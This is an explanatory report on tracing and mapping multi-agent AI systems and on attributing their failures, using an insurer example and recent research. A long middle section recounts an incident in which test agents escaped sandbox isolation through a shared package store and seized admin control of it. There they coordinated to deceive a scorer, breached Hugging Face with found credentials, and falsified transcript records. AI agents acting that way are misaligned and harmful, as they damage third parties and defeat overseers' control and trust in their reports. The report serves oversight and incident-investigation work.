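| Step | Started by | Agent | Action | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Intake agent | Open a record for the claim | 00:00:20 |
| 2 | None | Assessment agent | Work out what the insurer owes | 00:01:00 |
| 3 | 2 | Policy reader | Read the policy | 00:02:00 |
| 4 | 2 | Invoice reader | Read the invoices | 00:02:00 |
| 5 | 2 | History reader | Read the earlier claims | 00:02:00 |
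| 6 | 2 | Photo reader | Examine the photographs | 00:02:00 |
| 7 | 2 | Assessment agent | Write the amount owed in the claims file | 00:04:00 |
| 8 | None | Payment agent | Pay the customer | 00:06:00 |

Software can rebuild the order of events from jumbled records by finding a step that no other step started and attaching the rest below it. This works for steps 2 to 7, which form a tree with the assessment at the top. Steps 1 and 8 remain separate because the three permanent agents pass work through the claims file, and no request carries the identifiers between them. Ordinary tracing software would therefore store the claim as three unrelated runs. To join them, the insurer could use the claim number as the run identifier and have each agent save its step identifier with whatever it writes in the file. The trace would then show that step 1 led to step 2, and step 7 to step 8.

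The trace would still not explain the payment, because engineers designed traces to find programs that are slow or crash, and all eight steps finished on time without an error message. For agents, the insurer has to add the instructions the parent gave in each handoff and the finding that came back. It also has to add the identifiers of the instance and its principal, and every read or write of a shared file, with the file's version. The employee can then search for the first step in which the figure 4,800 appears. If the garage's invoice gives $480.00 and the invoice reader's finding gives $4,800, the search takes a few minutes and requires no AI.

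A tree also allows each step only one parent, the step that started it. Step 2 started step 7, but the amount the assessment agent wrote in step 7 depended on the findings from steps 3 to 6. Grafana's *Instrument agent dependencies and workflows*, documentation for a monitoring product, describes how a developer can instead list several parents for each model call, so the record becomes a graph in which lines can merge as well as branch. A second graph shows the steps around those calls, such as retrieving a document or validating an answer.

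The developer has to pass the identifiers along at each handoff. If the developer declares no parents, Grafana's software shows the calls as unconnected points. Even if the developer declares the parents of step 7, the record would list all four, although the invoice alone may have determined the amount.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

An organisation can combine traces from different tools only if the tools use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes names that many monitoring products accept. Greptime (2026), a database company, points out that tracing already had standard step types for web requests and database queries but none for calling an agent.

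OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds several types of span, including ones for creating an agent, invoking it and running a tool. The fields for an invocation include the agent's name, identifier and version, the model, and a conversation identifier. Another field shows whether the agent runs as a remote service or in the same process as the program that calls it.

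These conventions cover part of what the insurer needs. The step for creating an agent is mainly for remote services, so a child agent that starts inside its parent's process might appear only as an invocation. As of April 2026, the fields for creating an agent didn't include a principal or a parent agent. An investigator can often work out the parent from the step that started the child, but the insurer would have to add a custom field for the principal.

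OpenTelemetry's example of an agent identifier looks like the identifier of an assistant stored with OpenAI. A stored assistant is closer to a specification than an instance, so its identifier might not show which invoice reader took a step. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, asks for a conversation identifier on every step and a unique name for each agent, so the seqtk run would have needed 20 names.

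The most important gap for an investigator is that, by default, the trace omits an agent's instructions and the messages it receives. This default is reasonable because the messages may be long and contain personal data, but an insurer that accepts it won't have a record of what its handoffs contained. The insurer could instead store a reference to each invoice and the version the agent read, which avoids keeping a second copy of the customer's documents.

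The names may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice directs readers to a separate repository for the AI conventions. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, describes these conventions as still in development and advises companies that adopt them to track versions. In the April text, OpenTelemetry asked that existing recording tools keep using their older field names unless a user switched to the new ones. Two agents in one company could therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name would miss the other agent's record.

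### Google's map of agent relationships

With enough traces, software can map agents' relationships from what they have done. Google Cloud's *View agent relationships* describes a product that combines trace data into a graph of agents and the Model Context Protocol servers they use. Users can click a node for details or view the same information as a table. The graph can include registered agents and agents that Google's software discovered.

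The documentation gives several limits:

- The agents must run on certain Google platforms, and on one of these they must also be registered.
- The graph omits models and most tools.
- If an organisation registers a Model Context Protocol server, the software classifies it as a shared resource and draws no lines to it.
- The graph uses traces only from projects in the same organisation.

The third limit hides the connections an overseer would most want to see. If the insurer's agents reached the claims file through a registered server, the server could appear on the graph with no connection to any of them. Google Cloud makes an exception for servers that belong to one application, such as those on its Cloud Run service, so the insurer could avoid this by hosting the server there.

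The insurer's map has 36 links. Google's view would omit the seven to the base model and the seven to the responsible managers. Of the other 22, six are to the claims file and 16 are between the assessment agent and its children. The view might draw those 16 as four lines, because it shows communication and has no separate line for creation or delegation.

A map from traces also includes only links that agents have used. A channel used once a year, for a rare kind of claim, would be missing until the first such claim arrived. AgentFlow, which extracts links from code, has the opposite weakness of including paths that no run ever takes. An overseer who compares the two maps can ask about each link that appears on only one of them.

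### Sampling and broken chains

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save on storage. The way they choose the sample makes an enormous difference. Five steps link the midnight claim's arrival to its payment: the intake agent opens the record, the assessment agent takes up the claim, the invoice reader reports a figure, the assessment agent writes the amount, and the payment agent pays it. If the software keeps each step independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of keeping all five is

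0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one run in 100,000. At 500 claims a day, the insurer would have one complete chain every 200 days. If the software keeps or discards whole runs, also with a probability of 10%, it saves 50 complete chains a day. Both methods store about 400 of the day's 4,000 steps.

If the insurer samples single steps, it could reconstruct almost none of its claims, but a graph that combines many traces would still look complete. Two linked steps are both kept in 1% of runs, or about five claims a day, so the graph would soon show every regular link.

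To keep whole runs, the program that handles the first step has to decide whether to record the run and pass that decision on with the identifiers. This still gives the employee only a 10% chance of finding the midnight claim. The software can do better by waiting until each run ends, then keeping every unusual run and a sample of the rest. However, it must store everything until then and be able to recognise which runs are unusual. A rule that keeps every payment above $2,000 would have kept the midnight claim, but not an overpayment of $200.

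OpenTelemetry lists the fields that recording software should fill in when a step begins, so that the software can use them to decide which steps to keep. When the step is creating an agent, these fields include the type of operation and the model, but not the agent's name or identifier. A company could set its software to record every agent's creation, but the software might not have the agent's name or identifier at that point.

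The insurer does not need to sample. If each of its 4,000 daily steps took up 100 kilobytes, including all its contents, the total would be 400 megabytes a day.

### How well language models find the cause

Often there is no wrong figure to search for, so somebody has to read the trace and judge where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tests whether language models can do this, using a dataset called Who&When. The dataset contains 184 failed runs, some from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled and some from systems that people designed. Each run has labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step.

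Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for a model to find the error in a log. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found the error, or did a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) quote results for one model of 51.1% to 54.3% for naming the agent but only 12.5% to 13.5% for naming the step. The step is harder to name because one agent may act many times in a run.

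Newer methods have improved on this considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model draw a graph of which steps used the results of which others. The model then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements and traces where each problem came from and what happened to it later. Finally, it compares the marked steps and judges which correction would have turned the failure into a success. For long logs, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

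In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, a second compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19. The correct answer was six. The table included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the second agent left it out, so the decisive error was at step 16.

Deng and colleagues also used a larger successor to the first dataset. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, and its developers made each one from a success. They replayed the run exactly up to a certain step and then inserted an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they kept only runs in which the error changed the outcome from success to failure, so they knew the cause. Deng and colleagues tested DeFA on 300 of these runs. With the language model GLM-5.2, the results were:

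| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro sample | Whole log at once | 67.4% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| Who&When Pro sample | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

The figures for naming the agent in the second dataset cover only 89 of the 300 runs. DeFA did better than seven other methods at naming both the agent and the step, but the comparison did not include several other methods from 2026.

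The insurer should expect results closer to the first two rows. With the same model, the simplest method found the right step four times as often on inserted errors as on the older dataset. The two datasets also differ in their tasks and systems, but inserted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. Some files may also contain background data that reveals where the errors were inserted, which *BLADE* (2026) removed before running its own tests. *RecordRoute* (2026) uses the inserted errors to analyse the parts of its method and natural failures to test how well the method locates errors.

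As the last column shows, an investigator who also reads the three steps on either side of the suggested one will find the natural error about 70% of the time with either method. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the simple method did slightly better on this measure, at 72.8% to DeFA's 69.0%. DeFA's main advantage is that it picks the exact step more often, which saves reading time.

Even with DeFA's accuracy, a model would identify the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases. The employee could use its answer to decide which steps to read first, but not to decide who is liable.

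### What the agent received

Part of the difficulty is that the Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not the full text it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the 184 failures can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

They built a dataset of 220 failures, called TraceElephant, from 380 runs of three systems. Software placed between the agents and their models recorded every request and response without changes to the agents' own code. Each trace also contains background data on how the developers had configured the agents and the system. Chen and colleagues then gave an AI agent the traces to investigate and removed parts of the record to see how much worse it did:

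| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without background data | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76% gain in finding the step, which is a relative figure equal to 13 percentage points. That is still a large effect for a change in record-keeping alone, and most of it comes from recording the inputs that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

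The midnight payment shows why a log should include inputs. A log of outputs alone would contain the invoice reader's finding of $4,800 and suggest that the invoice reader made the error. But the program that turned the scanned invoice into text may have dropped the decimal point, so that the invoice reader received "4800" and reported it correctly. Without the recorded input, no attribution method could determine which of the two was at fault.

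### A complete record can still be hard to read

Even with a full trace of the run and the correct answer to the task, the agent in Chen and colleagues' tests identified the step that caused the failure in only 30.3% of cases. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step and check what changed raised this only to 33.3%. Without the correct answer, it identified the step from the trace alone in 26.1% of cases.

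Early errors were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One, a system in which a central agent plans the work and directs the others. Chen and colleagues divided the runs into thirds and found that accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third, 19% in the second and 52% in the last. They suggest that a poor plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, whereas a late error tends to produce an obvious contradiction nearby. An investigator who works backwards from the visible failure could therefore stop too soon.

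People also disagree about what caused a failure. When experts labelled the TraceElephant failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then settled the unclear cases together.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the cause of a failure is defined. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and if a later agent had the job of catching the mistake, they blame that agent instead. Suppose the invoice reader misread the amount and the assessment agent was supposed to check it against the invoice. Deng and colleagues would blame the invoice reader, while Chen and colleagues would blame the assessment agent. The trace is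 the same either way, so the insurer has to decide in advance which agent is responsible for which checks.

### Failures without a decisive step

Both definitions assume that a decisive step exists. One way to test this is to restart an agent many times from each point in a failed run and measure how often it succeeds. If one step caused the failure, the success rate should fall sharply at that step.

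In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for 107 failed runs by two coding agents. They also asked four leading language models to mark the first mistake in each run. The chance of success did not drop at 66% of the marked steps, and only 7 of 188 answers identified the decisive step. Models from different families chose exactly the same step in 21 of 57 cases. The two newest models marked mistakes in 18 of 20 runs that had succeeded.

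A mistake may therefore not be the cause of a failure. The agent might have recovered from it, or the run might already have been almost certain to fail. Shen and colleagues studied coding agents, so the results could differ for a team like the insurer's. Still, the results are a good reason to look for the first mistake and the cause separately.

Restarting a run is a better test than reading its record, but it is expensive. If the insurer restarted the midnight claim 20 times from each of its eight steps, it would have to pay for 160 partial runs. With 20 restarts per step, an estimated success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the insurer could not reliably detect small drops in the rate. It would also have to run the test on copies of its systems so that the payment agent did not send more money. It could restart the agents only if it had saved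 the state of the claims file and each agent's context at every step.

The success rate may fall gradually, with no sharp drop anywhere. In a constructed case, the insurer accepts payments up to 10% above the correct amount. A customer is due $480, and the invoice reader, the assessment agent and the payment agent each add 9%, perhaps by rounding up or choosing the higher of two rates. Each agent's own change is within the limit, but the payment is

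$480 × 1.09³ ≈ $622

or about 30% too high. If the insurer corrects any one of the three agents, the payment falls to about $570, which is still over the limit of $528. It has to correct two of them. No single step therefore meets Deng and colleagues' definition of a decisive error.

The same can happen when agents vote. If the insurer's three fraud-checking agents all wrongly reject a claim, changing any one vote would still leave the claim rejected two to one, even though the votes together caused the rejection. An investigator would do better to look for what the three agents had in common, such as their base model.

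*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for such cases with a dataset of 289 expert-labelled failures in which several attributions can be valid. This is fairer to a method that names a reasonable cause, but the insurer still wouldn't know which agent to change first. A complete trace of the $480 claim would show all three additions and their sizes. The insurer could then choose the cheapest pair to correct, or add a check on the total before payment.

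Some failures have causes that predate the run. A 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, as Deng and colleagues summarise it, covers failures of design, coordination and verification. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the taxonomy classifies whole runs and can't be used to test whether a method finds the right step. But for a design failure, knowing the type may be more useful than knowing the step. The payment agent's only limit was the $10,000 maximum, so it could have made the same kind of error on any claim. The trace of one run shows that the agent followed its instructions. To find out how many other customers it overpaid, the employee has to compare the payments with the invoices on every claim handled under that version of the instructions.

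## Finding links that nobody declared

The insurer can trace work through the claims file because its developers know the agents share it. Agents can also affect one another through connections that no developer recognized, and those links will be missing from both the trace and the map.

### How undeclared links arise

An undeclared link requires only something that one agent can change and another can observe. At the insurer, for example, any of these could happen:

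- To save time, a policy reader leaves a converted copy of a scanned policy in a temporary folder. On a later claim, another policy reader finds the copy and uses it, including any errors in the conversion.
- The assessment agent saves a note that a certain garage overcharges. The payment agent uses the same memory store, reads the note and starts holding back the garage's money.
- An agent describes a fault on a message board meant for staff, along with a way around it. Other agents read the post and skip the step that failed.
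- The insurer and a competitor both have agents that book hire cars on the same website. One agent books 50 cars, the price rises, and the other agent starts offering its customers smaller cars.

In the last case, the agents belong to different companies and exchange nothing except their effect on a price.

Agents can start an undeclared link by accident. In its technical report on an incident in July 2026, OpenAI describes agents in training that wrote notes into shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test a system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone, and began using the same place to cooperate. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to tasks where the tool was switched off.

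### The contact list in AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment in which several language-model agents work towards a common goal and talk in a group chat. In 2025, one of the agents invented a contact list. The agents later treated the list as a real file, and four of them searched for it over four days.

The chat was a known channel, so it would have been on any map of the experiment. The undeclared link was a dependency on one false statement, which four agents relied on in their work. File logs would do little to reveal it, because no agent can open a file that doesn't exist. An overseer would have to find the earliest mention of the list and check whether the agent that mentioned it had ever created or opened such a file. Repetition makes this kind of error hard for the agents themselves to catch, because by the time a fourth agent joins a search, three others seem to confirm that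 the file exists, although all rely on the same claim.

### A message board among isolated agents

The July 2026 incident was much larger. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. But they could all install software from the same internal package store, Artifactory, and see traces there of what other agents had requested.

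Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and agents that were stuck on one looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of these agents discovered that it could create folders in the package store, and it used a folder's name to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the folders and sent over a thousand messages in the same way. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that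 these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages.

The agents soon worked out how to generate correct answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Instead of simply submitting the answers, the agents organised large projects to deceive the scorer, and some looked for clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials it had found on the public internet. Over the next two days, agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its internal systems. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

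The board also created a chain of command. The agent that had started it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. This new agent became a coordinator, sending about 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. OpenAI had given the coordinator no authority over any of them, and in an inventory it would have looked like any other test agent.

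### What OpenAI's records showed

Some people at OpenAI knew about agents' message boards well before the attack. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving each other notes in the package store on 12 May, and an internal team saw an agent using them around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged probing of the research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

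On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package store made it unavailable. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. OpenAI let the tests resume on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the board or the significance of the messages.

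The link was undeclared in the sense that several employees had seen it, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. A dated map entry, such as "ExploitGym agents exchange messages through the package store, seen 27 June", might have led somebody to ask on 7 July whether the rebuilt store allowed the same thing.

The connection to Hugging Face took longer to find. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigation also found the address of OpenAI's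 package store and the same outside account. Neither company could have made this match from its own records alone.

### What investigators had to reconstruct

OpenAI had kept a great deal of data, but little of it described relationships between agents:

| Question | What the records contained | What investigators had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents used the board? | A transcript of each run | Which of tens of thousands of transcripts mentioned it |
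| What did they send? | About 1.2 million entries on the board | How the entries fitted together into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files |
| Who wrote each message? | A name that the agent had chosen for itself | Which transcript contained the action that wrote it |
| When did an agent act? | Approximate start and end of its run | The time of each step in between |
| Who gave work to whom? | Requests scattered among the messages | The chains of assignments |

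Wijk and colleagues estimated when an agent acted by looking for moments when it happened to see the current time, for example in a website's reply. They assumed that the agent worked at a steady pace between those moments, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Names caused confusion too. Many messages contained "PHASEONE", part of an agent's name that the investigators first took for a project phase. They also couldn't be sure at first that each name referred to a single agent. The agents had a similar problem, and after one accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys for this purpose, though one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

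The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much to read themselves. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues caught these errors but expect they missed others. They saw no sign that the model had deliberately misled them, but they could not rule it out.

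Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. All the cases they found were small experiments. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts appear to conflict, unless the monitors rely on a different log from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received, and neither report settles this. An overseer can guard against altered transcripts by comparing them with a second record, such as a log of the agents' network requests, kept on a system the agents can't reach.

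### Four ways to infer a link

An overseer who suspects undeclared links can look for shared access to a resource, coincidences in timing, repeated text, and unexpected network traffic. There seem to be no published error rates for these methods on agents that formed links by themselves, but the July incident shows how each method can go wrong.

**Common access** is the easiest to check. The overseer lists every place where one agent can write and another can read, including caches, temporary folders and error logs. The list would have included OpenAI's package store before any agent used it. However, this method produces many false links. If 20,000 agents could reach the store, they formed almost 200 million possible pairs, while the 1,200 agents on the board formed at most 719,400, or 0.4% of that total. The list is therefore more useful for deciding which places to watch or close than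 for deciding which agents are connected. It also misses places the overseer doesn't know about. Some of OpenAI's agents, for example, shared files through outside services they should not have been able to reach.

**Timing** can show influence as it spreads. About a fifth of the agents on the board were involved in the Hugging Face effort when one of them confirmed a way to read files from the company's servers. The share then rose quickly to over 90%, which suggests that the news spread through the board.

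But agents can also act together because something else affects them all. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs, but a program that used only timing would link all of those agents. Chance also produces false links. 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would report about 50 links even if none existed.

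Searching for agents that react to each other quickly can miss slow links. One agent on the board set up a personal mailbox, and another left a message in it about five hours later, which a search for reactions within an hour would have missed. Some agents also left behind small programs that reported to the board after the agents had submitted their work, so an overseer can't assume that two linked agents ran at the same time.

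**Repeated text** is strong evidence of a link if the text is unlikely to arise twice. The credentials that connected OpenAI's case with Hugging Face's were long random strings, so a coincidence was practically impossible. Ordinary wording is much weaker evidence, especially when agents run on the same model. The agent with the mailbox created it about five hours after another agent had created one, but Wijk and colleagues believe that the second agent came up with the idea independently. A program that matched text would probably have reported that one copied the other.

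Matching also fails when agents change the form of what they send. Most of the board's 1.2 million entries were encoded fragments of files. The investigators identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 (77%). Reid and colleagues warn of a harder case, steganography, in which agents hide messages inside text that looks normal.

**Unexpected network traffic** gave OpenAI its main warnings, on 27 June, 4 July and 19 July. Such alerts show that something is wrong but not which agents are connected. They can also be easy to dismiss, since probing a network is not very surprising in a test of hacking skills. Traffic to an approved service may raise no alarm, and the agents sent their messages as requests to a package store that they had permission to use.

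In this case, the contents of the store would have revealed more than the volume of traffic. The relevant part of the store held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million belonged to the message board, and Wijk and colleagues had the impression from a first inspection that less than 5% of the rest came from normal use. An employee who opened a few dozen entries at random would very likely have noticed the unusual use.

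The agents also wrote openly in their reasoning that they had found a message board. OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement in hindsight, about a known incident. The system would help less with agents that don't mention a link in their reasoning.

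The most reliable evidence of an undeclared link combines a record of one agent writing a message with a record of another agent reading it. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on such evidence, which was available only because OpenAI had stored full transcripts.

### Planting known links

To estimate how many undeclared links a search has missed, an overseer can create some on purpose and see how many the search finds.

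Suppose a tester at the insurer plants 50 links in a copy of its system, without telling the staff who maintain the map. In one, a history reader leaves an invented policy number in a temporary folder, and a photo reader picks it up. The staff search for links as usual and find 42 of the planted ones, or 84%. Because 50 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%. With 500 planted links and the same rate, it would narrow to about 81% to 87%.

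The average can hide poor detection in one kind of channel. If the tester planted ten links in each of five kinds of channel, the staff might have found all ten in four of them and only two in the fifth. The total would still be 42, so the tester should report each kind of channel separately, although results based on only ten links each will be rough.

A search that reported every possible pair of agents would recover all 50, so the insurer also has to check a sample of the reported links and count how many are real. The test covers only the kinds of link the tester thought of, and few people would have thought of folder names in a package store.

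Wijk and colleagues used real messages in a similar way. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to its author in the transcripts they had. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. Of the 15 sampled messages that concerned the attack, they could trace three to an author in that set, and a closer search by OpenAI found six. This showed that most of the relevant agents were missing from the set.

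OpenAI then searched for all ExploitGym transcripts mentioning the board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The sample supports this reasonably well, although 99 out of 100 is also compatible with a true figure of about 95%.

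Part of the gap came from technical resets that returned an agent to an earlier state and deleted its recent history. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending.

### Comparing two methods

The insurer can also estimate the number of missing links without planting any, by comparing the results of two search methods. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second.

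Suppose one method finds 120 links, another finds 90, and 72 links appear in both results. The second method has found 72 of the first method's 120, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all links, then its 90 links are 60% of the total:

120 × 90 ÷ 72 = 150

Together, the two methods have found 120 + 90 − 72 = 138 different links, so about 12 are still missing.

This calculation assumes that the second method is equally likely to find links the first one found and links it missed. In practice, some links are harder than others for every method to find. Suppose the insurer has another 50 links through a channel that neither method covers. The three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 150, but the true number is 200. The insurer would think it was missing 12 links when it was missing 62.

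The estimate can also be too high if some links are false. If 12 of the first method's links and nine of the second's are false, and none of these are among the 72 in common, removing them leaves 108 and 81, and the estimate falls to about 122. Two methods that specialise in different channels will also have few links in common, which raises the estimate. The insurer should remove false links before calculating the estimate and choose methods that cover the same channels but use different evidence, such as file logs and agents' transcripts.

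The July investigation shows how easily different searches can miss the same thing. Wijk and colleagues had a model search all the transcripts for communication outside the main board. It found several other channels but missed one, in which agents wrote messages into the descriptive fields of stored files. The researchers found that channel only when they searched separately for agents that had tried to delete or change messages.

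OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that went through the package store. For messages that went elsewhere, the investigators had only their scans of the transcripts, which suggested that these messages were a small minority. But OpenAI had selected most of those transcripts because they mentioned the main board, and the 100 sampled messages also came from that board. Two agents that communicated only through an outside service could be missing from both the transcripts and the sample.

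## Using the map to decide where people should look

The insurer's staff cannot watch 2,003 agents a day, so they have to choose which ones to check. Even an incomplete map helps, because software can use it to calculate how far an agent's errors could spread and where a check would catch the most errors.

### Three measurements on the insurer's map

An agent's reach is the set of agents and systems that a fault in it could affect. Software finds this set by starting at the agent, following every link that carries information or instructions, and repeating this from each new agent or system until it finds no more.

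On the insurer's map, this gives an unhelpful answer. The three permanent agents all read and write the claims file, and the assessment agent exchanges messages with every child, so a fault in any agent can reach the other six. The result is more useful if the software follows links only in the order of work on a single claim:

| Agent | Other agents within reach on the same claim |
|---|---|
| Intake | 6 (assessment, the four children and payment) |
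| Assessment | 5 (the four children and payment) |
| Each child | 2 (assessment and payment) |
| Payment | None |

For common dependencies, the software works in the opposite direction, starting at a shared node and counting the agents that rely on it. All seven kinds of agent rely on the base model, three use the claims file directly, and six answer to the claims manager. A fault in the base model could affect 2,003 agent instances a day, and a fault in the invoice reader's instructions could affect 500.

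To find nodes that many paths pass through, the software finds the shortest path between each pair of agents and counts how many of these paths cross a given node. This count is the basis of a measure called betweenness centrality. The insurer's six agents other than the assessment agent form 15 pairs, and the shortest path for 14 of those pairs runs through the assessment agent. Only intake and payment can affect each other without it. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) uses betweenness to choose where to place malicious agents when testing a network.

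A map can also show whether a path bypasses people. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a program that checks a workflow before it runs. The program checks whether the workflow can reach a destructive tool and whether a person must review the work between two sensitive actions. Missing human reviews were common among the 18 workflows it examined. The insurer's map shows the same gap, since no path from the intake agent to the payment agent passes through either manager.

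### Wide permissions and wide reach

The payment agent has the most powerful permission at the insurer, because it alone can send money, up to $10,000 at a time. But on a single claim, its mistakes can't mislead any other agent. The intake agent can only read and write records, yet its mistakes can mislead all six other agents. An overseer who ranked agents by permissions would probably place the intake agent low on the list.

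An agent's reach, or "blast radius", can extend beyond its permissions, but some definitions consider only permissions. *SoK* (2025) describes methods that count the resources an agent can access in a permission graph. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a child's maximum blast radius always lies within its parent's. If reach depended only on permissions, a fault in the invoice reader could affect only the invoices it can open. But its finding can also change a payment, which is outside its permissions. *Airlock* (2026) points out that even if each agent gets its permissions from a single parent, agents in other branches may read the files it writes and act on them.

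Overseers need both rankings. Permissions show what an agent could do directly, and reach along information links shows whom it could mislead.

### How Recursive Governance spreads a failure

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) presents an algorithm that calculates what one agent's failed test means for the others. The paper is for financial institutions, which already keep inventories of their statistical models.

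The algorithm needs to know which agents use which others' output and whether each agent passed its latest test. Each agent also has an impact score I from 1 to 10, an autonomy score A from 1 to 5, and a tool score T. Each tool adds between 0.5, for reading internal data, and 5, for irreversible actions such as wire transfers, and the total is capped at 20. The agent's own risk score is

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

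The algorithm then goes through the agents in order, reaching each one only after everything upstream of it, and adds penalties:

Combined score = R + 15 × (failed agents upstream) + 5 × (blocked agents upstream)

An agent that passed its own test becomes blocked if any agent upstream has failed or is blocked. The combined score does not affect this decision and only indicates severity.

This order exists only if the links contain no cycles. The insurer's assessment agent and its children form a cycle, because instructions go out and findings come back. Narayanan and Nagaraj deal with cycles by splitting an agent into copies, one for each round. Here, one copy of the assessment agent gives the instructions and another combines the findings. If the invoice reader fails its test, invented scores for the insurer give this result:

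| Agent | I × A | T | Own score | Penalty | Combined score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 25 | 3 | 16.2 | 0 | 16.2 | Validated |
| Assessment, giving instructions | 35 | 3 | 22.2 | 0 | 22.2 | Validated |
| Invoice reader | 20 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 0 | 12.2 | Failed |
| Assessment, combining findings | 35 | 3 | 22.2 | 15 | 37.2 | Blocked |
| Payment | 50 | 8 | 33.2 | 20 | 53.2 | Blocked |

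The other three readers stay validated, but the insurer can't run only part of an agent. In practice, it would have to stop the assessment agent, which would stop all claims.

Splitting agents into copies also requires the organisation to set a maximum number of rounds in advance. That is reasonable for the insurer, where findings come back once per claim. It works much less well for agents that keep editing the same files, because nobody knows beforehand how many times they will affect one another.

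The graph is also limited to links between agents. If the invoice reader failed because of a fault in the base model, the algorithm would still mark the other three readers as validated, even though they run on the same model. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend agents when a provider releases a new model version, but this would not catch a fault in the current one.

The only test of the algorithm was a simulation with 17 invented agents, 15 links and no language models. When a trade-execution agent was made to fail, the algorithm blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running. The rule blocks everything downstream by definition, so this result confirms that the program follows the rule, but not that real failures spread this way.

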